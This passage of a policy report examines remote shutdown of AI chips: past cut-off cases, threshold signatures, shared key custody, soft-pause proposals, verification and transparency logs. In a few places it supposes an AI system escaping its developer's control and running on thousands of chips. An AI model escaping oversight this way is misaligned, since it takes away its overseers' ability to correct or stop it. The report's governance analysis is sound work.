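| Newag trains, 2022 | Newag, according to the hackers | A "safety system" | Days in a rival's workshop | Passengers and the operator | Hackers got the trains running, and Newag sued |
| Stolen farm machines, 2022 | Unclear, probably the dealer or manufacturer | Theft | Before the thieves could use them | Nobody known | None for the thieves |
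| ICC prosecutor's email, 2025 | Disputed between Microsoft and court staff | US sanctions | Within about three months | The court's staff and partners | The court changed its software |
| Satellite images for Ukraine, 2025 | US government | A pause in support | Days | Ukraine's forces and the people they protect | Access returned after Ukraine accepted a ceasefire proposal |
| Nayara's software, 2025 | Microsoft | EU sanctions | Within ten days | No clear evidence | Microsoft restored it two days after the court's notice |
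| Israeli unit's cloud services, 2025 | Microsoft | Its terms of service | 50 days after the press report | Unknown | No known reversal |
| Russian Starlink terminals, 2026 | SpaceX and Ukraine | Unauthorized use | Hours | Ukrainians not yet on the list | Russian units looked for substitutes |

A private company usually carried out the cut-off, even when a government's decision led to it. Companies have a good reason not to cut customers off lightly. Milward told the British committee that Microsoft wouldn't last long as a business if it chose to do so. But Charlie Maynard, a member of the committee, pointed out that the US government has "a much bigger stick" than any customer.

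A company that fears penalties may cut off more than the law requires. Microsoft probably did this to Nayara, and Anthropic disabled two models for everyone when the government had ordered it to exclude only foreigners. A chipmaker that delivered operating licences might likewise stop delivering them to a foreign developer under US sanctions, even if no official asked it to. The developer would then have trouble finding anyone to sue, since the government could say it had never ordered a shutdown and the chipmaker could say it was obeying the law.

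In most of the cases, the stated purpose roughly matched the use. SpaceX wanted to stop unauthorized terminals and did. The worst mismatch is Newag's trains, where, if the hackers are right, a supposed safety system protected the company's repair business. The ICC sanctions fall in between. They named individuals but made it harder for the whole court to work, which may well have been part of the intention.

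Newag's trains, the farm machines and Starlink all combined information about location or movement with a way to stop the equipment. This combination helped an army under attack in Starlink's case, and apparently let Newag punish its customers for going to a competitor. The technique was much the same, so its purpose depended on who chose the places and who was on the list.

Only Nayara quickly reversed its cut-off through a court, and it had unusual advantages. Microsoft has a large business in India and a subsidiary there that an Indian judge can summon. An American agency that refused to license Nayara's AI chips would have no business or subsidiary in India, so Nayara would probably have to sue in the United States. The foreign owner of a disabled chip would therefore probably wait longer than Nayara's two days for any help from a court.

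### What carries over to AI chips

An AI developer would find it harder to escape a shutdown than most of these targets did. Dragon Sector could copy and study the trains' software, but a chip with a hardware root of trust wouldn't run firmware that hackers had altered to skip the licence check. The ICC could replace its office software, but a developer that lost 25,000 licensed chips would need to find as many replacements. Few companies make good AI chips, and if all their chips needed licences from the same controller, switching suppliers wouldn't help.

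The Nayara case also points to a danger for developers that rent their compute. Nayara couldn't open files it kept with Microsoft, and a developer that kept its model weights only in a cloud account would lose the model as well as the chips if the account were closed. It could protect itself fairly cheaply by keeping copies with another provider or on its own drives. Owners of disabled chips would be less likely to lose their weights, which are normally stored on separate equipment that would still work.

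None of the cases shows how to gain a lasting lead in AI by cutting off a rival. Ukraine's advance after the Starlink cut-off suggests only that a sudden outage can help in a battle. No controller gained the use of the equipment it stopped, so the cases are examples of denial and provide almost no evidence about seizure. The stolen harvesters do suggest that anyone planning to capture licensed chips by force would also need the cooperation of whoever signed the licences.

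These cases can't show how often people who can shut off equipment or services remotely misuse that power. If a government asked a cloud company to cut off ten customers and the company refused nine times, the public might hear only about the one time it complied. Successful threats to cut someone off are just as hard to count.

Some cut-offs may also have been mistaken for ordinary faults. The trains failed in 2022, but the hackers' explanation did not become widely known until 2023, and SPS learned the cause only because its losses were large enough to justify hiring them. An operator that gave up and sent its trains back to Newag might never have learned why they had stopped.

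## Requiring several parties to authorize a command

Microsoft didn't need anyone else's approval to cut off Nayara, and an agency that signed every operating licence by itself wouldn't need it to stop a developer's chips. The usual remedy is threshold authorization, a rule that a command is valid only if at least *t* of *n* key holders sign it. Under a three-of-five rule, two corrupt officials can't issue a command by themselves, and the other three can still issue one if two are unavailable.

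### How a chip checks for several signatures

The simplest method is to give each party its own private key and store all the public keys in the chip. Petrie and Aarne give a short program that a FlexHEG could use to check updates to its rules. The guarantee processor ignores signatures from anyone not on its list of signers, counts each signer once, and checks each signature against that signer's public key. It accepts the update once it has enough valid signatures.

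A threshold signature needs only one public key. Each party holds a share of the matching private key, and any *t* of them, but no fewer, can produce an ordinary signature together without assembling the whole key.

The shares work because two points determine a straight line but one point doesn't. Suppose the secret is 7 and the line is *y* = 7 + 4*x*. Party 1 receives the value at *x* = 1, which is 11, party 2 receives 15, and party 3 receives 19. Any two of them can work out the line and see that it equals 7 at *x* = 0, whereas one party's number is compatible with any secret at all. A parabola takes three points to determine, so it gives a threshold of three. (Real schemes use enormous numbers, and the parties combine partial signatures without revealing their shares.)

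The design in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* fixes the public key in the chip's circuits. Threshold signatures would suit it because the parties could later divide the same private key among a different group without changing any chips. However, nobody could be sure that former members had deleted their old shares. A threshold signature also doesn't usually reveal which parties signed, so it would be harder to identify who had taken part in an abuse.

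Neither method helps if the chip still accepts firmware that the chipmaker alone has signed, because the chipmaker could then remove the rule.

### Nuclear weapons and the internet's root key

Sastry and colleagues cite permissive action links on nuclear weapons as a precedent for shared control of AI chips. The US Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety* describes these links as devices that prevent anyone from arming or launching a weapon without the right code. Under a separate two-person rule, at least two cleared people who understand the task must be present whenever anyone has access to a weapon.

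These measures can stop a rogue officer but not the president, who has sole authority to use US nuclear weapons. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2019) notes that several nuclear-armed countries give one leader the legal authority to order an attack, and that the two-person rule divides only the ability to carry out that order. Nuclear practice is therefore a better model for protecting chips from an insider than from a head of government.

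The internet's root key is a closer parallel. Computers that look up web addresses can check signatures to confirm that the answers aren't forged, and all those signatures depend on one root key. Using the key requires three of the seven smart cards issued for the device that holds it, according to *Key Ceremony Roles* by IANA, which coordinates the internet's names and addresses. The three volunteers who activate the cards must come from separate organizations, and IANA's *KSK Key Management Policy v3.8* excludes anyone affiliated with the organizations that run the system. IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists 14 of these volunteers, seven for each of two sites, from 13 countries including Chile, Sri Lanka and Zimbabwe.

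The volunteers normally meet four times a year, and each meeting produces signatures for three months. In April 2020, the pandemic stopped most of them from traveling. According to Domain Incite (2020), the existing signatures would run out at the start of July, and the checks would then begin to fail. Digital Watch's *ICANN announced modified DNS root zone key-signing key ceremony* (2020) reports that four volunteers therefore sent the keys to their safe-deposit boxes to staff, who stood in for them. The staff planned to produce nine months of signatures instead of three, in case the next meeting was impossible too. This was a sensible way to avoid an outage, but it removed the volunteers' independent check on the staff. Whoever controls AI chips might use a real or invented emergency to ask keyholders to hand over their keys in the same way.

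The volunteers' nationalities also offer less protection than they seem to. Both sites are in the United States, and each keeps the smart cards and the devices that hold the key in two safes in the same room. A US government willing to raid a site would find both the cards and the devices there. *Proposed Process Flow No. 6*, an option the US government considered in 2008, would have been harder to defeat this way because it divided the key itself among several organizations.

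### Signing to run and refusing to run

Suppose five parties control a chip's operating licences, and three must sign for the chip to keep running. If three refuse, only two are left, which isn't enough. In general, if running needs *t* of *n* signatures, then *n* − *t* + 1 refusals shut the chip down:

| Signatures needed to run | Who can keep a chip running | Who can stop it |
| --- | --- | --- |
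| 1 of 5 | Any one signer | Only all five together |
| 2 of 5 | Any two | Any four |
| 3 of 5 | Any three | Any three |
| 4 of 5 | Any four | Any two |
| 5 of 5 | Only all five together | Any one signer |

A stricter rule for running therefore makes a shutdown easier, which is easy to miss. Ansari suggests that requiring approval from "all or a majority" of a set of governments could reduce any single party's control over an off-switch. A majority rule would do that, but if every government had to approve each licence, each would have an off-switch of its own. (The same is true of a proposal by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, that chips should need signatures from three international bodies.)

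Security designers may have a thief in mind rather than a corrupt signer. *Embedded Off-Switches* recommends requiring several parties' signatures so that nobody can run chips with one stolen key. Raising the threshold from one of five signatures to four of five would force a thief to steal four keys, but it would also let any two signers stop everyone's chips by refusing to sign.

Aarne and Petrie suggest the opposite rule to protect against abuse. A licence from any one of several major states would be enough to keep chips running, so all of them would have to refuse before anyone's chips stopped. But any one of those states could also keep a dangerous AI system running, or license chips smuggled into its territory.

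Signers can also refuse to license some chips while licensing others. Under a four-of-five rule, two signers who favor firm A could refuse to license firm B's chips but keep signing for A's. The other three could retaliate by refusing to sign for A, which might deter the first two but might also leave both firms without working chips. Under a three-of-five rule, it would take three signers to stop B, and the other two couldn't block A in return.

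### Abuse and failure

The choice of threshold is easier to see with an order to disable chips that otherwise keep running. Suppose there are five signers, each of whom is corrupt with probability 0.1 and, separately, unavailable with probability 0.1. Abuse is possible if enough signers are corrupt to issue an unlawful order. A lawful order fails if too few signers are available. Under a three-of-five rule, the probability that at least three are corrupt is

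10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086

or about 0.9%. A lawful order fails if at least three are unavailable, which has the same probability. The other thresholds favor one risk over the other:

| Signatures needed to disable | Probability of abuse | Probability of failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 of 5 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 2 of 5 | 8.1% | 0.05% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 8.1% |
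| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

Requiring all five parties to authorize a command almost eliminates abuse, but a real emergency order would fail two times in five. If emergencies and opportunities for abuse are equally common, requiring four of the five is better than requiring three only when an abuse would do more than nine times as much harm as a failure. Requiring all five is better than requiring four only when an abuse would do more than 729 times as much harm as a failure.

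Adding signers can reduce both risks. If five of nine signers must approve a command, each risk falls to about 0.09%, though nine trustworthy and independent signers may be hard to find.

The International Association for Cryptologic Research, a professional body for cryptographers, needed all three of its trustees to decrypt the votes in its 2025 election. One trustee lost his key, so the association had to void the election, according to Schneier's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*. Slashdot's *Cryptographers Cancel Election Results* reports that the association then decided to require only two of the three trustees. That rule would have saved the election, but it would also let two trustees secretly decrypt votes without the third.

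The calculation looks worse for operating licences, because a corrupt signer who refuses and an honest one who is in hospital have the same effect on the chip. With the same probabilities, each signer fails to sign 19% of the time. If three of five signers must approve a licence, it is blocked when at least three fail to sign. The chance of that is 5.1%, nearly six times the 0.9% for either cause alone. The chance of a blocked licence is 65% if all five must sign and 0.02% if any one is enough. Long licences would help with absences, since a missing signer might return before the old licence ran out, but not with a corrupt signer who was prepared to keep refusing.

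### Signers who answer to the same government

All these figures assume that each signer is corrupt or honest independently of the others. Suppose instead that three of the five are a regulator, a state-owned laboratory and an auditor that depends on government contracts. If all three do what their government wants, and that government has a 10% chance of being corrupt, the probability of abuse under a three-of-five rule is also 10%, rather than 0.9%, whether or not the other two signers are honest.

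A four-of-five rule would still help, because the government would need one of the two outsiders to agree, which lowers the probability of abuse to 1.9%. But if all five parties answer to the same government, the probability is 10% whatever the threshold. For a unanimity rule, that is 10,000 times the probability given in the table.

Signers in different countries might also become less reliable at the same time. In a war, allied governments might all see reasons to disable a neutral country's chips. If the war raised each signer's probability of approving an abusive command from 0.1 to 0.5, a three-of-five rule would allow the abuse half the time.

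A chip could enforce some independence by counting only one signature from each country. This would stop a government from adding friendly agencies to the list, though not from pressuring its allies.

### Changing the rules that chips enforce

A FlexHEG's rules would need updates as AI changed, so someone has to decide which updates are valid. In Aarne and Petrie's basic scheme, the approvers are a few major states or groups of states. The chip stores their public keys from assembly onward and accepts a new update only if all the approvers have signed it. Each update has a lifetime, for example three months, after which the chip locks down or falls back to a restrictive set of rules. If the approvers can't agree on a replacement, a majority of them can extend the current update.

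Requiring unanimity makes it hard for one group of states to use the rules against another. It also lets the most risk-tolerant approver limit how strict the rules are, because it can veto anything stricter. Agreement would take longer with more approvers, which is a problem if AI is changing quickly. Smaller states might have to share one approver's key, and would then need their own way of deciding how to use it.

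The lifetimes are meant to force owners to install updates. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the earliest versions might last only a month, so that the approvers could fix bugs quickly, and that later versions could last longer. But if the lifetimes could not be extended, any approver could threaten to let every chip lock down when the current update expired.

This would be especially dangerous if one of three approvers, X, had secretly freed its own chips from the rules. X could refuse to sign anything, and within three months it would be the only one with working chips. The majority extension prevents this, because the other two can extend the current update without X. But X could still veto new updates, and so hold the others to rules it had escaped.

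The number of signatures required matters too. With three approvers, an extension needs two signatures, so any two approvers can block it and make demands of the third. If one signature were enough, nobody could block an extension to make demands, but X could cheat by agreeing to a stricter update, secretly extending the old one, and keeping the old rules in some of its own data centers.

Aarne and Petrie consider two ways to catch or prevent this double signing. Chips could report which version they are running, although X might claim that the chips in its secret data center had been lost in transit. Alternatively, a guarantee processor could hold each approver's private key, number everything it signs, and refuse to sign two conflicting versions. They leave the details of the second method to further research.

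Voting is an alternative to approvers. An update would need *k* of *n* votes, and some states, or even large companies, could have several votes each. A single member could block a repair only if it had more than *n* − *k* votes. If a repair needs seven of ten votes, for example, a state would need at least four to block it alone.

Voting would let a large enough coalition write rules against one member. The coalition might slow down a type of chip or model that mainly one state uses, perhaps to make that state share its technology. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to demand enough votes to block updates, which would in effect restore the approvers' vetoes. They also point out that some states might accept the risk, since a coalition could use the same power to restrain a member that was becoming too dominant.

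Petrie and Aarne suggest different voting thresholds for different changes. Replacing the whole system might need a supermajority, while adjusting a number within an agreed range might need fewer votes. An update could change who signs future updates. If that took only the three of five votes needed for an ordinary update, three signers could remove the other two in a single vote and control the chips permanently. A rule that no signer could be removed without their own signature would prevent this, but it would also protect a signer who had become corrupt.

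### Approving training runs one at a time

Sastry and colleagues propose using shared control as a "start switch" for large training runs. Chips would begin a run only after every party had signed it. The signers might include government regulators, independent auditors or an international body. This is a milder power than withholding operating licences, because a refusal would stop only the proposed run and the developer could go on serving its customers.

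A signer who favored A could still hold back its rival B by approving A's next model and repeatedly asking B for more safety tests. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that the scheme could spread power by preventing anyone from acting alone, or "concentrate enormous power" in each party with a veto. They consider it speculative and perhaps justified only in extreme circumstances.

The signers would also need to know what they were approving. A developer might have to reveal the size of the run, the data and the training method, which competitors would like to see. Sastry and colleagues suggest that zero-knowledge proofs, which use cryptography to prove a claim without revealing the information behind it, might let a developer show that a run met certain conditions. That could work for checking that the run stayed within a compute limit. It is harder to see how a proof could show whether the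 finished model would be dangerous, because even the developer may not know.

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements and finds four that would require an authority to approve training in advance. Approval from one authority needn't involve several signers.

Ansari found no prototype of multiparty control over training and gave it the lowest of four feasibility ratings. The signatures are well understood, but open questions remain about who should sign, how to manage the signers' keys, how much delay the approvals would add, and what should happen when a signer doesn't answer. If silence counts as refusal, every absent signer has a veto. If it counts as consent, someone who wanted a dangerous run approved could try to knock the careful signers offline until the deadline passed.

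Al Ramiah and colleagues instead propose shared control after training. Chips would encrypt a model's weights as they trained it, and in the more advanced versions several parties would have to cooperate to decrypt them. A regulator, a treaty organization or a group of safety evaluators could assess the model before its release. If every party had to agree and there were no backups, losing one key could make a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars permanently unreadable, much as happened with the cryptographers' votes.

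### Who should hold the keys

The best signers would have different interests, answer to different people and understand what they were signing. Governments have the expertise and can resist threats, but they have the most to gain from disabling a rival's chips. Independent experts, like the volunteers for the root key, have less to gain but are easier to bribe or arrest. AI companies understand the technology but compete with the firms whose chips they could stop.

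The protection also depends on who can dismiss and replace the signers. Suppose an order to disable chips in the United States needed signatures from three of five people: two agency heads, a federal judge, a member of Congress from the opposition party, and an official from an allied country. A president who could replace both agency heads would still need one of the other three. If the president also filled empty seats with acting replacements, removing the judge would provide the third signature.

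Coercion can shut chips down more easily if they need signed licences to run than if they need a signed order to disable them. To force through a disable order, a government has to make signers use their keys, and signers abroad can refuse. To stop licensed chips, it only has to prevent enough signers from signing, by arresting them or destroying their equipment. If a licence needs four of five signatures and two of the signers live in the capital, the police could shut down every chip by detaining those two. Where *t* of *n* signatures are required, keeping fewer than *n* − *t* + 1 signers, and their equipment, in any one country would prevent this.

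An importing country could protect itself by insisting on its own key. *Embedded Off-Switches* suggests using different keys for different batches of chips, to limit the damage if a key is stolen. For example, the same feature could let the Indian government license every chip sold in India, so that no foreign state could switch those chips off by refusing to sign their licenses. Indian developers would then depend on their own government's restraint, and other countries could not remotely stop a dangerous system in India.

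Backups make the loss of a key less serious but give thieves more to steal, so the root key's managers set a higher threshold for recovery than for ordinary use. BTW Media's *DNSSEC key rollover and the governance of irreversible mistakes* reports that recovering certain master material takes five of seven separate share holders, whereas three of seven officers can activate the key. If each person had an independent 10% chance of being unavailable, a recovery attempt would fail 2.6% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for ordinary use. The higher failure rate seems acceptable for an operation that should rarely be necessary.

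Replacing a compromised key can take much longer than recovering a lost one. About 500 days into the latest change of the DNS root key, more than 95% of the systems that check signatures had adopted the new key, according to CircleID's *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover*. Those systems could install a new key, unlike a chip whose public key is fixed in its circuits.

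## Limiting what a single command can do

Requiring several signatures doesn't help if enough of the signers want to abuse a command. Some designs therefore restrict the command itself, so that even a unanimous group can't do certain things with it. Each restriction also removes an option that might be useful in an emergency.

### Permission for every chip or none

*d/acc: one year later* (Buterin, 2025) proposes a command that can't single anyone out. Buterin would rather regulate AI through legal liability, but if that proved too weak, he would want the ability to cut the world's available compute by about 90–99% for one or two years at a critical time. This "soft pause" would give people time to prepare.

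Every industrial-scale AI chip would have a trusted component that lets it keep running only if three major international bodies each provide a signature every week. At least one of these bodies would have no military affiliation. Consumer hardware would be exempt. The signatures would be the same for every chip, so the bodies would have no practical way to authorize one chip without authorizing all of them.

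If the same signatures license every chip, a controller can't use them to shut down one firm and spare the others. Suppose firms A, B, C and D have 25,000 chips each. If any of the signing bodies refuses to sign, all four firms stop, so a controller who favors C gains nothing by refusing. The controller can't cut A off by interfering with deliveries either, because A could copy the signatures from C or anyone else. By contrast, a licence made for one chip's random number works only on that chip, so a controller could withhold licences from A alone.

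The three bodies might still refuse in public and secretly send C their signatures. As an optional safeguard, Buterin suggests that chips also require cryptographic proof that the signatures have appeared on a blockchain, a public ledger. C's chips would then reject any signatures that A couldn't also read.

The main drawback is that the bodies can't stop one rogue cluster. If an AI system escaped its developer's control and was running on 2,000 of A's chips, the bodies would have to shut down all 100,000 to stop it. They would probably hesitate, and someone would have to cut the power instead. The scheme could also be slow. If an emergency began just after the weekly signatures went out, the chips would keep running for almost seven more days.

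Buterin thinks a pause enforced only by law would gradually gain exemptions, especially for armies, and that enforcing it through hardware would make exemptions difficult. But an army could still exempt itself in advance by ordering chips without the trusted component.

If some chips were outside the scheme, an all-or-nothing command could cut off some firms but not others. Suppose C also has 2,000 old chips that don't need signatures. A pause would raise C's share of the four firms' compute from 26% to 100%. At the speed assumed earlier, those 2,000 chips could perform about 3.7 × 10²⁵ operations in two years, more than three times the EU's threshold for extra obligations. Any one of the three bodies could give C this advantage by refusing to sign.

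The scheme would also take years to reach Buterin's target. Under the earlier assumptions about how fast new chips outnumber old ones, the bodies would control 90% of compute after 3.3 years and 99% after 6.6. Buterin calls the pause a stopgap because he thinks whatever takes a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop five years later.

Buterin repeated the idea in December 2025, after Senator Bernie Sanders called for a moratorium on AI data centers. He replied that it would be better to prepare a "pause button" for later, according to Stocktwits' *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders’ Call*. He also favored treating very large clusters differently from consumer hardware, as ChainCatcher's *Vitalik responds to the controversy over the suspension of AI center construction* (2025) reports. One critic objected that a soft pause was naive without military enforcement. According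 to Coinlive, Buterin agreed that it would be daunting, but said the same was true to some extent of almost every proposal for dealing with powerful AI.

### Computing that no command can stop

Petrie and colleagues suggest a baseline ruleset that would let small clusters keep working no matter what the controller refused to sign. Aarne and Petrie would set the maximum size of these clusters to match the compute that malicious actors could get anyway, for example by networking consumer chips. A lower limit would burden honest owners without stopping determined actors.

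Each chip would have to confirm that its cluster was small and that the cluster's outside connection was too slow for it to work as part of a bigger one. That connection might have to be very slow. A 16-bit copy of a model with 10 billion parameters is 20 gigabytes, and sending one every 38 minutes, the interval in one of the long-distance training runs described earlier, takes only about 70 Mbit/s, which is slower than many home internet connections.

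Suppose the limit is 16 chips and a controller refuses to renew B's licences. B's 25,000 chips become about 1,560 separate clusters. B can't train a frontier model on them, but it can probably keep serving many of its customers, because one copy of a finished model needs only a few chips. The limit would protect B fairly well from a sudden outage and from threats to its revenue. It would also let a dangerous AI system keep running if it had already spread to those chips.

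Owners might try to evade the limit by combining several small models into one larger system. Petrie and colleagues expect splitting a system up like this to make it perform worse, so somewhat stricter limits could compensate.

The baseline could also include workloads that the authorities had approved irrevocably, such as particular models and common scientific simulations. Petrie and colleagues point out that if the authorities approved most popular models, most chips that serve customers could run without a licence. Developers would need licences mainly to create new models. A controller could then hold back B's research but couldn't take its approved products offline.

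However, nobody could recall an approved model that turned out to be dangerous, and people may not discover what a model can be misused for until long after its release. The approvals could also be unfair. If the authorities quickly approved each of A's new models and kept delaying B's, B could run only its old ones. And a state that could approve its own workloads might exempt itself from an international agreement.

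### Slower, shorter or later

A command could be limited to slowing chips down. Suppose no command can take a chip below half speed. B, which uses 40% of its compute to serve customers, could stop training and keep serving all of them. The controller could still make a 100-day training run take 200 days, but couldn't paralyze a bank or an army by switching off the AI it relied on. A dangerous AI system would also keep half of its compute. The minimum speed would have to be fixed in the hardware, or the controller could lower it with an update.

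Slowing the links between chips would be more precise, because large training runs depend on fast links much more than running finished models does. *How to Catch a GPU* compares eight proposals for international agreements, of which five include limits on bandwidth or delay and four include kill switches.

A shutdown could also expire automatically. A chip that needs an operating licence normally stays off without one, but it could be designed to restart after 30 days and then run for at least 90, whatever the controller did. The controller could then take away at most a quarter of B's computing time, which would make it much harder to give A a lasting lead. In an emergency, 30 days should be enough for police to reach most domestic data centers. A temporary shutdown wouldn't help with a smuggled chip in a country that refused to cooperate, because the smuggler could wait for it to restart.

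Buterin's pause has no such limit. He wants it to last one or two years, but it would end only when all three bodies signed again, so any one of them could prolong it.

With a waiting period, chips would not enforce a new restriction until, say, 30 days after the signers announced it. B could use the time to go to court, warn its customers and copy its model weights to another provider. The delay would prevent plotters from using the restriction in a surprise attack, but it would also prevent a government from using it against an AI system that was already out of control. An exception for emergencies would weaken the protection, because the controller would probably decide what counted as one. Limiting emergency shutdowns to three days might help, although three days could be long enough for a coup.

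Waiting periods may suit agreements between rivals better. Petrie and colleagues describe binding commitments, in which owners make their chips follow certain rules for a fixed time and can't undo this early. For example, two states might commit their chips to a limit on training for a year, and promise to renew the commitment three months before it ended. If one state failed to renew, the other would have three months' warning. The chips themselves can't easily enforce the promise to renew. Petrie and colleagues suggest the states could take turns committing a few chips at a time, so that neither risks much by going first.

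### Rules about future rules

A chip could also reject certain kinds of update, no matter who signed them. It could easily check, for example, whether a rule names particular serial numbers or lasts more than three months. But a chip can't judge whether a rule is fair. Aarne and Petrie doubt that anyone could write a precise technical version of a ban on rules that advantage or disadvantage particular states.

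A ratchet, which lets the rules become more permissive but never stricter, would be simpler. Aarne and Petrie note that it needs little new technology, since manufacturers could let owners decline updates. Owners would then install an update only if it gave them something they wanted. They wouldn't have to worry about a future government adding an off-switch or making their chips report to it. But the authorities couldn't force anyone to install a security fix, or tighten the rules if AI turned out to be more dangerous than expected.

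The authorities could instead start with very strict rules and relax them. Aarne and Petrie imagine this happening after a major AI incident. New chips would refuse all workloads above a moderate amount of compute, and the authorities would add exceptions as they learned what was safe. However, the limit would become less effective as algorithms improved, and a ratchet would prevent the authorities from lowering it in response.

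### Evidence without an off-switch

Verification-only systems produce evidence about how owners use their chips but can't disable anything. Aarne and Petrie argue that such systems would do little to help a government abuse its power, because owners would always know what they were proving and could refuse an unlawful demand. A FlexHEG could work this way, but rival states would both have to trust its processor.

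Two proposals from 2026 avoid the need for a chip that both sides trust. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, describe a device that records the traffic between an AI data center and the outside world. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, builds a whole system around such recording:

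1. Devices called network taps copy the traffic entering and leaving the AI servers, and compute digital fingerprints of it.
2. The rival state's verifier receives only the fingerprints. The owner keeps the traffic.
3. Later, the verifier picks some fingerprints at random. The owner must load the matching data into an isolated computing facility on its own site.
4. Each side's computers check the data against the fingerprints, rerun the work to see whether they get the same output, and look for violations, such as a forbidden training run.
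5. If the computers agree, both sides receive the result. The underlying data never leaves the site.

The owner might worry that the verifier's taps leak secrets, so a splitter gives the owner a copy of everything the taps send out. The simplest splitter is made of glass fibers fused together, so both sides can inspect it under a microscope.

Random checks make this affordable. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 checks would have a 96% chance of exposing an owner who misreported 0.1% of its records, regardless of the data center's size. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

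A failed check doesn't stop any chips, and it might not mean that anyone cheated, since a hardware fault or software error could also cause a mismatch. Cankaya warns that an agreement would soon collapse if the verifier treated every error as a violation, but that cheats would be harder to deter if they could blame malfunctions. Suppose cheating is worth $100 million to an owner and the checks would catch it 95% of the time. A penalty of just over $105 million is enough to deter it. If the owner can successfully blame malfunctions for half of the failed checks, the penalty has to be over $210 million.

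Cankaya leaves open what an investigation would involve, because that is partly a political question. Governments would have to investigate and punish violations by ordinary means, such as fines, sanctions or a refusal to sell more chips. Avellar and Grunewald take this approach to export controls. Because the US export-control bureau is short of staff, they propose that exporters or accredited auditors do much of the checking and that the bureau act on the findings.

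A verifier with bad motives could make false accusations, but would have to persuade someone to act on them. Persuading them would take time, which would be dangerous if the accusation was true and an AI system was already causing harm. *How to Catch a GPU* treats cutting the power to a whole data center as the last resort. Barnett suggests that states which didn't trust the monitoring might switch off or disconnect their chips and let rival inspectors confirm it. They would then also lose the economic benefits of running existing models.

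Aarne and Petrie use a simple model to ask when states would keep an AI agreement. Keeping it is worth 1 to each state, winning an AI race is worth *U*, and losing the race or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. If a race would end in catastrophe with probability *p*, and the first state to break the agreement would otherwise win with probability *q*, breaking it pays only if

*U* × (1 − *p*) × *q* > 1

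With *U* = 1.5 and *p* = 0.1, a state would need a 74% chance of winning. If winning were worth twice as much as keeping the agreement, a 56% chance would be enough.

In a verification-only agreement, *q* should stay fairly close to 50%, because the other side's chips are unrestricted and it can respond as soon as it detects cheating. If the chips enforced the rules themselves, a state that had secretly freed its own would have a longer lead while the others worked out how to free theirs. But a verification-only agreement could collapse more suddenly, since both sides could switch all their chips to forbidden work at once.

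Verification also covers only the chips the verifier knows about. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that verification can't rule out research and training in secret data centers. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Some of the rest belong to smaller known companies, but hundreds of thousands to millions have no known owner. Satellites can reliably find data centers that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but might miss smaller ones.

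## Public logs that reveal tampering and secret commands

A controller can abuse even a limited command, and the target may be the only one who notices. A transparency log would make such abuse visible to others. The log is an append-only public record in which anyone can detect a deleted or altered entry. If chips obeyed only logged commands, a controller couldn't use its signing key in secret.

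### How a log shows that nothing has changed

A log relies on hashes, the digital fingerprints mentioned earlier. A typical hash function turns any file into 32 bytes, and changing one letter of the file gives a completely different result. Suppose a log has eight entries:

1. The operator hashes each entry.
2. The operator joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves four hashes, then two, and finally one, called the root.
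3. The operator signs the root and publishes it with the date and the number of entries.

The root depends on every entry, so nobody can change an entry without changing the root.

An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the log. To check entry 3, a reader hashes it and asks the operator for the hashes of entry 4, the pair 1–2, and the group 5–8. Combining the four hashes in order should give the published root.

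A consistency proof shows that the operator has only added entries. Suppose the log had four entries yesterday and has eight today. Yesterday's root is the hash of the group 1–4. The reader combines it with the hash of the group 5–8 and should get today's root. If the operator had altered entry 2 overnight, the result wouldn't match. Other sizes can take a few more hashes. *RFC 9162*, a technical specification for such logs by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, includes an example in which a log grows from three entries to seven and the proof contains four hashes.

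The proofs stay small because doubling the size of the log adds only about one hash to each proof. In a log of 2²⁰ (about a million) entries, an inclusion proof needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes, and a consistency proof needs at most 21. The 100,000 chips in the earlier example would need 73 million licences a year if each licence lasted 12 hours, and an inclusion proof in a log of that size would need at most 27 hashes.

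### What Certificate Transparency has caught

The best-known system of this kind, Certificate Transparency, protects websites. A browser checks that it has reached the real google.com by verifying the site's certificate, which a certificate authority has signed. Any of the hundreds of authorities can issue a certificate for any site. In 2011, attackers broke into the Dutch authority DigiNotar and used its keys to issue hundreds of false certificates, according to Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025). Many browsers now reject a certificate unless it comes with evidence that at least two public logs have accepted it.

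On September 14, 2015, an authority owned by Symantec issued a certificate for google.com that Google hadn't requested. Somogyi and Eijdenberg (2015), in *Improved Digital Certificate Security*, report that Google discovered it through the logs. EFF called this the first reported case of its kind. Symantec then admitted to issuing 23 test certificates without the domain owners' knowledge. Sleevi (2015), in *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security*, writes that Google found several more with the logs and "a few minutes of work". After another audit, Symantec reported 164 more and 2,458 for domains that nobody had registered, so its first report had covered less than 1% of the total. An outside researcher later found another 108 bad certificates in the logs, according to TechTarget's *Certificate Transparency snags Symantec CA for improper certs*.

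In a more recent and less encouraging case, a Croatian authority called Fina issued 12 unauthorized certificates between February 2024 and August 2025 for 1.1.1.1, an internet address that Cloudflare uses for a public service. Fina said they were tests, and Cloudflare found no evidence of misuse. But although Cloudflare runs both a log and a monitoring service, it didn't notice the certificates until outsiders pointed them out in September 2025. Its monitor failed to send alerts about certificates for numerical addresses, and Cloudflare had too many certificates for its staff to review by hand.

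Cloudflare also called the discovery lucky. Unlike browsers, most programs that use 1.1.1.1 accept certificates that aren't in any log, so Fina could have issued these without logging them.

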